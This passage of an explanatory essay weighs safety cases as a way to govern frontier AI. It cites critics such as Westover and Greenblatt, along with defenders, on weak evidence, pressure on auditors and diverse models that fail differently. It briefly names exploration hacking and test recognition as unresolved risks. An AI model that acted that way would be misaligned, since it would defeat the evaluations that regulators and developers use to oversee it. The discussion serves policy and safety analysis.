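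Requiring tests also doesn't ensure that good tests exist. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relies on methods nobody has yet developed, both for evaluating severe risks and for outside audits. For the same reason, Lifland expects that decisions to block a model will involve disputed judgements, but would still rather have the government make those decisions than the companies.

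### Weak evidence in a convincing form

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes making safety cases the main way to control the speed of AI development. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, companies would rely on unprincipled judgements instead, commercial pressure would push auditors to accept them, and dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval". Westover also objects that a rule about releasing models does not address the risks of building them or of having the research stolen.

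The office manager's case shows how easily a weak judgement can look like a result. A developer who replaced the guess of one in 1,000 with one in 10,000 would cut the total from 6.9% to 2.5% without any new evidence, and could do so without being dishonest. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case gets people into the habit of arguing that a model is safe instead of trying to find out whether it is.

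*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment for mostly producing justifications for models that already exist, when changing the design is hardest. In established safety engineering, people use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. In the email example, the reviewer's doubt about staff records was useful because the developer could still add a rule.

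Defenders reply that companies already make these judgements when they release a model, and that a written argument lets other people dispute them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain these decisions. Writing a safety case can also reveal a problem. Only an attempt to work out what a complete case would need led an expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* to consider using several AI models with different faults, so that they would not all fail together.

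The reply is convincing for the email assistant, because its manager can see which guess matters and pay for better evidence. It is less convincing for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the missing evidence may not exist. An honest safety case for such a model would probably list exploration hacking or test recognition as an open defeater, and a regulator could reasonably refuse approval on those grounds. Westover doubts that regulators would refuse under commercial pressure, and a better-written case would not give them the power or the will to refuse.
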